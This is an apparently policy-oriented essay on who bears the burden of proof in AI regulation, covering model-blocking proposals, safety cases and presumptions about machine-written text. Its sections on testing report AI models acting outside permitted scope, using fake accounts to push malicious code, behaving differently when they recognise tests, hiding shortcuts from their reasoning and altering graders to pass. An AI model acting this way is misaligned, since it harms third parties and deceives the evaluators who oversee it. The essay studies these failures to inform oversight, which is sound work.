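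Anthropic also wants the government to have such a power, with limits. Days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. In a policy framework published that month, Anthropic (2026) offered several ways to do this. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

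Under one option, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

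The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to ask a court for any of these remedies and forbid it to rely on its own view of the risk.

This comes close to placing an evidential burden on the developer, because a company without a proper evaluation could lose the right to release its next model. The government would bear the legal burden of proving a violation. If a competent evaluator could not decide whether a model was dangerous, the agency would have no grounds to act. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that developers might look for a lenient one, and suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random.

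In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Tech Times UK's summary of that report, *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the government could seek to block a model only if severe harm was both foreseeable and "imminent". Severe harm would mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

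The word "imminent" could exclude some of the most serious cases. A model that helped a group build a biological weapon over two years might pose a foreseeable risk to thousands of people, but a judge could reasonably doubt that the risk was imminent. Anthropic's June framework required only a "significant" risk. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

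Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Under that provision, a developer would have to show that it had taken care, as in the Canadian pollution cases, but not necessarily that its model was safe.

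*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the senators had not published a text and that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing the news outlet Punchbowl, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions and wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks.

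Other proposals in Congress include a House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would expand the independent audits in the Illinois law. Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for restricting models. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The table compares the June letter with California's law and the more detailed federal proposals:

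| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | If time runs out | If the evidence is inconclusive | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export letter | Anthropic needed a licence, with no published standard | No deadline, so the restriction stayed until Commerce lifted it | Commerce could keep the restriction | Narrow review, and no ruling |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish plans and reports, and the state must prove any violation | No approval period | Released | The state sues for penalties |
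| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer must submit to testing, but nobody has to prove safety or danger | Released | Released | No blocking decision to review |
| Anthropic's June framework | The agency must show a listed violation | Under one option, emergency restrictions lapse unless a court upholds them | Released | The agency may have to sue, and developers get a fast appeal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce must show a foreseeable, imminent risk of severe harm | The model stays available until a judge acts | Released | A judge decides whether to suspend the model |
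| Senate draft, as reported | The developer might have to prove reasonable steps; the burden on danger was unclear | No deadline reported | Unclear | The company could challenge a block |

The Senate draft differs from Anthropic's in who has to go to court, which may matter as much as the wording of the standard. An agency that must sue before it can block a model has to prove its case, and the model usually stays available while the judge decides. If the agency can block the model first, the company has to sue, and it loses sales in the meantime. American courts also tend to ask only whether an agency had a reasonable basis for a technical decision. When the evidence is inconclusive, an agency would probably lose if it had to sue but might well win if it could block the model first.

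The difference is greatest for models that people can download. An agency that wins its lawsuit a month after publication cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Maldonado accepts this and would put any evaluation requirement for downloadable models before publication, although she wants the government to prove its case against models on a company's own servers.

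## Whether a developer can prove that a model is safe

If no developer can prove that a model is safe, a law that requires such proof bans every model it covers. Whether a law has that effect depends on what the developer must prove and how good the available tests are. Research from 2026 gives some idea of how far a regulator can trust those tests.

### The objection that nobody can prove safety

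Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous once. They can't try every request that users will make, so no number of good results proves that the model is safe. A model that fails once in every 1,000 requests on average has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests. Passing all 3,000 therefore gives reasonable confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and at that rate a model that answers a billion requests would fail a million times. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like the ones in the test, and people who want a weapon may deliberately look for requests that make the model fail.

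The usual reply is that the law rarely requires certainty. A drug company has to show that a drug is acceptably safe for a stated use, not that it can never hurt anyone. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI. It defines a safety case as a structured argument that the probability of a system causing a catastrophe in a particular setting and period is below a stated limit, such as 0.1 per cent. Six British industries already use safety cases, and the affirmative safety proposal would require something similar with lower probability limits.

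This answers the objection in principle, but a developer may still lack the evidence to meet the standard. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates of rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range rather than a clear line. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. For example, if specialists think a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on a test of laboratory skills, a regulator could require stronger safeguards from a score of 40. The margin allows for errors in the specialists' estimate, but it also imposes the stronger safeguards on more models that are safe without them.

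### How to build a safety case

The developer starts with a claim specific enough to check. In the method Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer describes the system and where it will run, lists the outcomes to prevent, and defends assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody will steal the model. The developer then divides the system into parts and considers how each could fail alone and how several could fail together. For example, a model and the filter that checks its answers might both fail on the same request.

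The supporting arguments depend on how capable the model is. A developer can argue that a weak model could not cause the harm even if someone removed its safeguards. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue that safeguards such as filters and monitoring would prevent the harm. If the model might get around those safeguards, the developer has to argue that it reliably behaves well. Showing this will probably take fundamental advances in research, because a model could behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. For the most powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues suggest that people may eventually have to rely on AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

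A safety case should also address the best arguments against it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside it, which would in effect put the AI system on trial. Someone other than the developer should write the risk case, because the developer has little reason to look hard for flaws in its own argument.

### An example with one weak step

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on its own servers for six months. It must show that the chance of the model helping someone carry out a nerve-agent attack in that time is below 0.1 per cent. The developer argues that the model is too weak to help. The table adapts Clymer and colleagues' argument for such cases, with invented figures for a regulator's confidence in each step.

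| Step in the argument | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists have listed every method of misuse that an attacker might find | Workshops with chemists and security experts | 90 per cent |
| A model that fails the test tasks could not help with any of those methods | A comparison of the tasks with the real work | 99 per cent |
| The model fails the tasks, even after extra training on correct answers | Test scores | 99 per cent |
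| The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it | The same training raises scores on harmless chemistry tasks | 99 per cent |
| The model will not gain the ability within six months | A freeze on updates and checks on new tools | 99 per cent |

If the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.90 × 0.99⁴, or about 86.5 per cent, which leaves a 13.5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong somewhere. A mistake does not by itself cause an attack, but if there were a 1 per cent chance that someone would exploit it within six months, the overall risk would be about 0.14 per cent, which is above the limit.

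The list of methods is the weakest step. Making the other four steps certain would reduce the risk only to 0.1 per cent, exactly the limit, while raising confidence in the list to 99 per cent would reduce it to about 0.05 per cent. Clymer and colleagues also consider this step hard to justify, partly because attackers can connect a model to other software in ways that testers did not think of.

The regulator could check the list by asking a second team to make its own without seeing the first. Suppose the first team found 20 methods and the second found 10, nine of which were on the first list. This suggests that the first team found about nine-tenths of all the methods, so there are about 22 in total, of which the two teams together found 21. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss a method that is hard to think of.

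### Models that notice the test

The example takes the test scores at face value, but an incident in July 2026 shows why a regulator should be careful about doing that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of seven models with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to XenoSpectrum's technology news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), models acted outside the permitted scope on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The attack failed, and AISI found no real harm.

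AISI then replayed the scenario in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they had recognised the test.

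This uncertainty makes a good result less informative. In the earlier example, safe models passed a test 90 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 20 per cent, so one pass lowered a 10 per cent estimate of danger to 2.4 per cent. If an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 60 per cent of the time, and a pass will lower the estimate only to 6.9 per cent. A failure would still raise the estimate to 31 per cent.

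Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. A developer that reports better behaviour should also have to report how often its model mentioned being in a test.

A regulator also can't assume that a new model is at least as safe as its predecessor. A September entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. If a rule let developers rely on a new model's similarity to an approved one, as makers of medical devices can, it would have to account for such increases.

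### Tests that have become too easy

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate becomes very imprecise when a model solves nearly every task in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), a post by a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's best estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law set a limit of 24 hours, neither the developer could show that this model was below it nor the regulator that it was above it, so the outcome would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

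METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also found that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator can therefore rely more on the trend than on a legal limit stated in hours.

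Models do worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer could cite such findings to argue that its model cannot yet do research unaided. But people have to mark this work, so repeating the test often would be slow and expensive for a regulator.

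Scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use during the test. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps changed both measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appeared to improve. A developer that wants its model to look weak would prefer a low cap, so the regulator should set the cap, based on what a serious attacker could afford.

### Hidden shortcuts and cheating

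Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs that a model is cheating or deliberately doing badly. This evidence is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A regulator that read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved greatly. Regulators should therefore ask every developer whether training penalised anything in the model's reasoning.

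METR asked OpenAI questions of this kind when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. An AI review of the model's reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered the checklist voluntarily, but a statute could make such answers compulsory and penalise false ones.

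Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage the systems that monitor it when tempted. The model did not, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A regulator can learn from this result only how the model responded to the temptations Google thought of, so outside testers should design different tests.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A model asked to fix a security flaw, for example, might alter the program that checks the fix, and the developer might then wrongly report that the flaw was gone. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July 2026.

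### Evidence that only the developer holds

Even a developer that looks for problems can miss them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked some records containing a fourth case, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic found the mistake because an outsider was going to see the records, which is a good reason for a regulator to require the records and not just the developer's summary.

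Outsiders may still be unable to publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions. A government regulator could read such evidence in confidence but might still be unable to reach a firm conclusion, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

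### When a company cannot rule out danger

Some developers have adopted their own rules for inconclusive results. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, including filters for dangerous questions and tighter security against theft of the model. The company did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model could do this. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions over the biological abilities of ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on its own, also without definitive evidence of danger.

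In effect, each company placed a legal burden on itself, but failing to meet it meant adding safeguards instead of keeping the model off the market. Wrongly requiring safeguards for a safe model therefore does less harm than wrongly banning it, as under the EU's AI Act. Legislators could copy this by requiring specific safeguards, rather than refusing approval, when tests are inconclusive.

A voluntary rule is weak because the company decides what it can rule out and can change the rule. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and relied more on regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Google still compares its models with preset danger levels. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and considers whether the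 model noticed the tests or deliberately did badly on them.

### Making the proof achievable

A regulator that receives an inconclusive safety case has alternatives to refusing it. If it ignores workable ones, its refusal might fail the necessity stage of a proportionality test.

The model could go to independent testers, who have less reason than the developer to run weak tests or report only the good results. But they can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and they make mistakes of their own. XenoSpectrum reports that some of AISI's July challenges mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network in seven of its ten runs with this flaw. All four of the earlier Claude incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, after a misconfiguration connected the model to the open internet. A regulator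 should have two laboratories run the most important tests separately.

The developer could instead make a narrower claim. If it offers a model only for reading X-rays, or only to laboratories whose staff it has vetted, it has far fewer methods of misuse to rule out. This strengthens the weakest step in the nerve-agent example. But everyone else loses access to the model, including people who would have used it harmlessly.

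Releasing a model to a few users first produces evidence that testers can't. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together try harder than testers to defeat safeguards, and that the inputs that cause the worst failures may be too rare to turn up in testing. If 1,000 early users send 300 requests each and nothing goes seriously wrong, the developer has the 300,000 clean results needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for requests of that kind. But a limited release reveals only failures that someone notices quickly, so it would miss a weapons plot that takes two years, or a model that behaves well until it has more users and more power.

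Finally, the regulator could grant approval for a fixed period. Clymer and colleagues recommend reassessing the safety case before any extension, and letting auditors revoke approval if new evidence undermines it. The period should be short while abilities are improving fast. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will handle tasks about three times as long in six months and ten times as long in a year. An attacker could then combine an approved model with much stronger tools than the testers had.

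Approval should expire unless the developer renews it. Otherwise, the developer would benefit from delay, as companies using hazardous chemicals in Europe have. Hospitals and businesses may depend on the model by the time approval expires, so the law could let existing customers keep using it for a short time if the regulator is late in deciding on renewal.

Staged release and expiry dates don't work for a model that people can download, because nobody can recall it and users can remove its safeguards. Its developer would therefore have to show that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without those safeguards, which gets harder as models become more capable.

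## Presuming that content or an account is not human

A developer that has to prove its model is safe can at least test it, but people who have to prove that they wrote their own words may have no records to show. Presuming that a machine wrote something also affects speech, which American courts protect from reversed burdens of proof much more strongly than they protect business.

### Machine words, absent authors and automated accounts

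People who call a post "not human" may mean that a machine produced the words, that no person vouches for them, or that no person controls the account. Suppose a woman who struggles with written English explains a complaint about a hospital to a chatbot, checks the letter it drafts and posts it under her own name. A machine produced the words, but she vouches for them and controls the account. If a man pastes chatbot answers into a forum without reading them, he controls the account but nobody vouches for the words. If a program posts a line of Keats every morning, a person wrote the words but the account is automated.

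*If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) gives a harder example. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting advocacy that nobody has read. More evidence about the text would not settle whether the volunteer stands behind these posts, because it is a legal question whether wanting to support the candidate is enough.

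A legislature should therefore decide which fact matters before it creates a presumption. An examiner wants to know who wrote the text, while a platform trying to remove a network of fake accounts wants to know who controls them.

### How accurate detectors have become

Most text detectors are programs trained on examples of human and machine writing. The best ones now make very few mistakes on long, unedited texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, a commercial detector, was the only one they tested that could keep wrongful flags to 0.5 per cent of human texts without losing accuracy.

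General-purpose models have since caught up. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 9,687 English texts that they could be confident people had written. Pangram flagged none of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught about 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Pangram also cleared all 495 human passages in a separate test by the research group Epoch AI, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Its competitor GPTZero cleared them all too, while a third detector, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 19.

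The results hold up fairly well on real applications. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted to an American graduate programme before ChatGPT existed. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of applicants and GPTZero, at its highest confidence level, 0.8 per cent. Each applicant had to submit at least five essays, so a detector had several chances to make a mistake. The error rates were much higher if the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed".

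Other detectors are far worse. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from zero to 100 per cent of them. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to bias. A statute triggered by "a positive result from an AI detector" could therefore rely on a very good test or a useless one, depending on the detector.

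Even good detectors have trouble with writing that people and machines produce together. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but between 38 and 80 per cent of the rewritten abstracts, depending on the detector and the period. The flags correctly identified machine help with the wording, but a university would be wrong to treat them as proof that the author had not done the work.

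Karr and colleagues then put the machine-written versions through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. The detectors flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the rewritten texts. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

Jabarian and Imas found that commercial detectors were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where the research was done. Many social media posts are shorter than that. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a cut-off chosen to flag 1 per cent of long human passages can flag a much larger share of short ones, because the scores of short texts vary more. It recommends that detectors return "not enough text" when a passage is too short.

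Asking a person to check the detector's answer may not help much. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which 4,600 participants identified machine-written self-descriptions only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. People who use AI for writing every day do considerably better, so a tribunal would need to choose its experts carefully.

### Watermarks, file histories and proof of personhood

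A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In one method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours words from one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured words by chance, and the probability of 140 or more is below one in 100 million. In a 20-word post, the probability of 14 or more is about 6 per cent, so the same proportion is much weaker evidence of a watermark.

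A watermark in a long passage is strong evidence that a particular model produced it. The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the passage, because the writer may have used a model without one or had another program reword the text. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its unreleased text watermark was highly accurate but easy to defeat by translating the text or rewording it with a different model.

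Provenance records attach a history to a file. Branum describes the C2PA standard, developed by a group of companies including Adobe and Microsoft. It uses a digital signature to show how a file was made and edited and whether anyone has tampered with the record. A record can show that a photograph came from a camera, but not that the scene was genuine. People can also remove the record.

Personhood credentials are meant to show that an account belongs to a real person. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed a version that would not reveal the person's identity to websites. An issuer would check that the applicant was a real person, perhaps by examining documents or scanning part of the body. The applicant could then use cryptography to prove to websites that the credential was valid without revealing the data behind it. World, a company co-founded by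 OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises and reports that nearly 18 million people have enrolled. But a verified person can still post machine-written text or let a program run the account.

| Tool | Did a machine produce the words or image? | Does a person stand behind it? | Does a person control the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Good evidence if the text is long and unedited and the detector is a good one | No evidence | No evidence |
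| Watermark | Strong evidence if found in a long text, little if missing | No evidence | No evidence |
| Provenance record | Good evidence if the record is intact | Some, if a named person or publisher signed the file | No evidence |
| Analysis of posting patterns | Weak evidence | No evidence | Some evidence of automation |
| Personhood credential | No evidence | No evidence | Shows that a real person obtained the credential |

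### How many flags are wrong

The share of flags that are wrong depends on both the detector and the proportion of content that is machine-made. Suppose 20 per cent of a million posts are machine-made, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of human posts. It will flag 180,000 machine posts and 40,000 human ones. If only 2 per cent of the posts are machine-made, it will flag 18,000 machine posts and 49,000 human ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flags will be wrong. The table also shows the results for better detectors.

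| Machine-made posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Machine-made share of all posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 180,000 | 40,000 | 18 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73 per cent |
| 97 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 2 per cent | 19,400 | 4,900 | 20 per cent |
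| 97 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 2 per cent | 19,400 | 98 | 0.5 per cent |

The last row uses the error rates that Desai and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon. These rates may be optimistic for new texts, because the model flagged 0.5 per cent of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of those articles may have been machine-written. As with tests of a model's safety, a detector that makes no mistakes on 9,687 human texts could still have a true error rate of about 0.03 per cent, which would mean roughly 300 wrong flags in this example instead of 98.

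Suppose the law presumes that a flagged post is machine-made unless its writer proves otherwise. In the second row, 49,000 people would have to prove that they wrote their own posts. If 40 per cent of them had drafts or other convincing evidence, the remaining 29,400 would lose. If the accuser bore the legal burden instead and had only the flag as evidence, the accuser would lose every case, because a flagged post would have only a 27 per cent chance of being machine-made.

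In the last row, a flag would make it more than 99 per cent likely that a machine produced the post. That would satisfy even the university in the earlier example, which wanted to be 90 per cent sure before punishing a student. But an accuser with evidence that strong can usually prove the case without a presumption. The presumption makes the most difference when the detector is poor, which is also when it does the most harm to honest writers. Even a good detector makes some mistakes, so the writer should always have a chance to answer. Like the accused who know the truth but cannot prove it, a writer without drafts or witnesses gets little help from special knowledge.

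### Speech cases in the US Supreme Court

American legislatures can usually reverse the burden of proof outside criminal law, but speech is an important exception. In 1954 California added an oath to the form that veterans used to claim a property-tax exemption, requiring them to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign government against the United States in a war. Lawrence Speiser and other veterans crossed out the oath and lost the exemption. Even if a veteran signed, the tax assessor could still reject the claim and leave him to prove that he had not engaged in such advocacy.

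In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the US Supreme Court assumed that California could deny a veterans' tax exemption to people whose advocacy was criminal. It still struck down the procedure, which made veterans prove that their speech was lawful, because the state had the burden of proving it criminal. Someone who has to prove that their speech is lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", so the burden discourages lawful speech as well. The objection does not depend on the threat of prison, since the veterans faced only a larger tax bill.

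*Speiser* concerned speech that people had already made. The US Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned permission to speak. Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have received a licence but prosecuted him anyway. The Court reversed his conviction and set three conditions for film censorship:

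- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- The censor must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any ban in the meantime must be as brief as possible.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system met none of these requirements. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the film's distributor won after six months. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported appeal. A law that required platforms to hold back suspected AI posts until their writers proved otherwise would have similar problems. The delay could make a post about tomorrow's election useless even if the writer eventually won.

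The closest case to a presumption about machine origin is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), although the government there wanted to presume that images were real. A 1996 statute banned sexual images that appeared to show children, including images made entirely by computer. According to the judgment on FindLaw, the government argued that it needed to ban both real and computer-made images because experts might be unable to tell them apart. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

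The government then asked the Court to treat the statute as shifting the burden of proof. Some defendants could escape conviction by proving that they had used only adult actors. The Court thought that putting this burden on defendants raised "serious constitutional difficulties". A person who had merely acquired a film might have no way to identify the actors or show that they existed. If the government found it hard to prove how someone had made an image, an innocent possessor would find it at least as hard. But the Court did not decide whether the burden could ever be constitutional, because this defence was too narrow. It did not apply to possession or help someone who had made the images without actors.

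Justice Thomas agreed with the result but thought it might change with the technology. The government could not point to anyone who had been acquitted by claiming that an image was computer-generated. If such claims ever made real abuse impossible to prosecute, he wrote, the government should be able to regulate computer-made images with a suitable defence or some other narrow limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child* notes that a ban with a fuller defence was the only approach the Court explicitly left open. Congress adopted such a ban in 2003. Image generators have since made Thomas's concern much more realistic, but an innocent possessor still has no easier way to find out where an image came from.

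These cases limit what governments can do, but a private platform can generally remove a post because it suspects a machine wrote it, without proving anything to a court. If a state pressures platforms to remove such posts, the writer may have to prove that a human wrote the post, without the protection these cases provide when the government acts directly.

### If machine output is not speech

Branum summarises three versions of the argument that the US Constitution's protection of speech does not cover what AI models produce. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that nobody knows the content of a model's output as the model produces it, so no human speaker is communicating. Peter Salib thinks the output is not the protected speech of the model, its developer or its user. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models do not intend to communicate. If these scholars are right,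 a state could regulate dangerous chatbots without meeting the strict tests that apply to laws restricting speech.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a family sued over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had spent months talking to an AI character. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let the family's product liability and negligence claims go ahead. But she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case did not resolve whether chatbot output is speech.

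Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objects to the consequences of this view. If the Constitution protects human speech but not machine output, someone has to decide which speech is human. No tool can show whether a person is behind a text, so she expects institutions to ask people to prove who they are or that they are human. That would threaten anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court protected when it struck down rules requiring political leaflets to name their sponsors. It would also exclude people without suitable documents.

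She fears that courts might allow this because of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults verify their age before viewing sexual material that the state may keep from children. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it regarded the burden on adults as incidental to a restriction on what children may see. A state that required everyone to prove they were human before posting could similarly claim that it was regulating machines and affecting people only incidentally.

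Her argument is strongest as a warning about laws that cover the whole internet. It is much weaker against a law about a known chatbot, because nobody in *Garcia* disputed that a machine had produced the words. Even if machine output is unprotected, a court must still decide who has to prove that a particular post is machine output. It could follow *Speiser* by requiring the state to prove that no person was behind the post.

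Branum also wrote in August 2026 that text classifiers were unreliable, but the results that Desai and colleagues published in December weaken that part of her case. They tested whether models could identify who had supplied a document's ideas as well as its words. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was right about the ideas nearly 97 per cent of the time in a sample of 860 documents. Their findings support her more important point that a classifier cannot show whether a person has adopted a text as their own. The woman with the hospital complaint would stand behind her letter even if the chatbot had suggested half of the arguments.

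The same research makes anonymity harder to protect. Without searching the web, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. It also identified the usernames behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. A whistleblower might ask an AI to reword a complaint to hide their style, although Desai and colleagues found that this helps only partly. A presumption against machine-written text would then penalise them for that precaution.

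### Labels, bots and disputed recordings

Governments have mostly required labels and disclosure rather than making writers prove that they are human. These rules place the burdens quite differently:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | A hidden label, a user's declaration or signs of AI generation | Developers, platforms and users | In force since September 2025 |
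| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Use of a chatbot, a deepfake or certain AI-written text | Developers and deployers | Applies since August 2026 |
| California's AI transparency law | AI-made images, video or audio | Large developers, then platforms and device makers | Duties begin in stages from August 2026 to January 2028 |
| California's bot law | A bot used to deceive people about a sale or a vote | Whoever uses the bot | In force since July 2019 |
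| Draft US evidence rule 901(c) | Evidence that AI fabricated an exhibit | The challenger, then the party offering the exhibit | Not in force |

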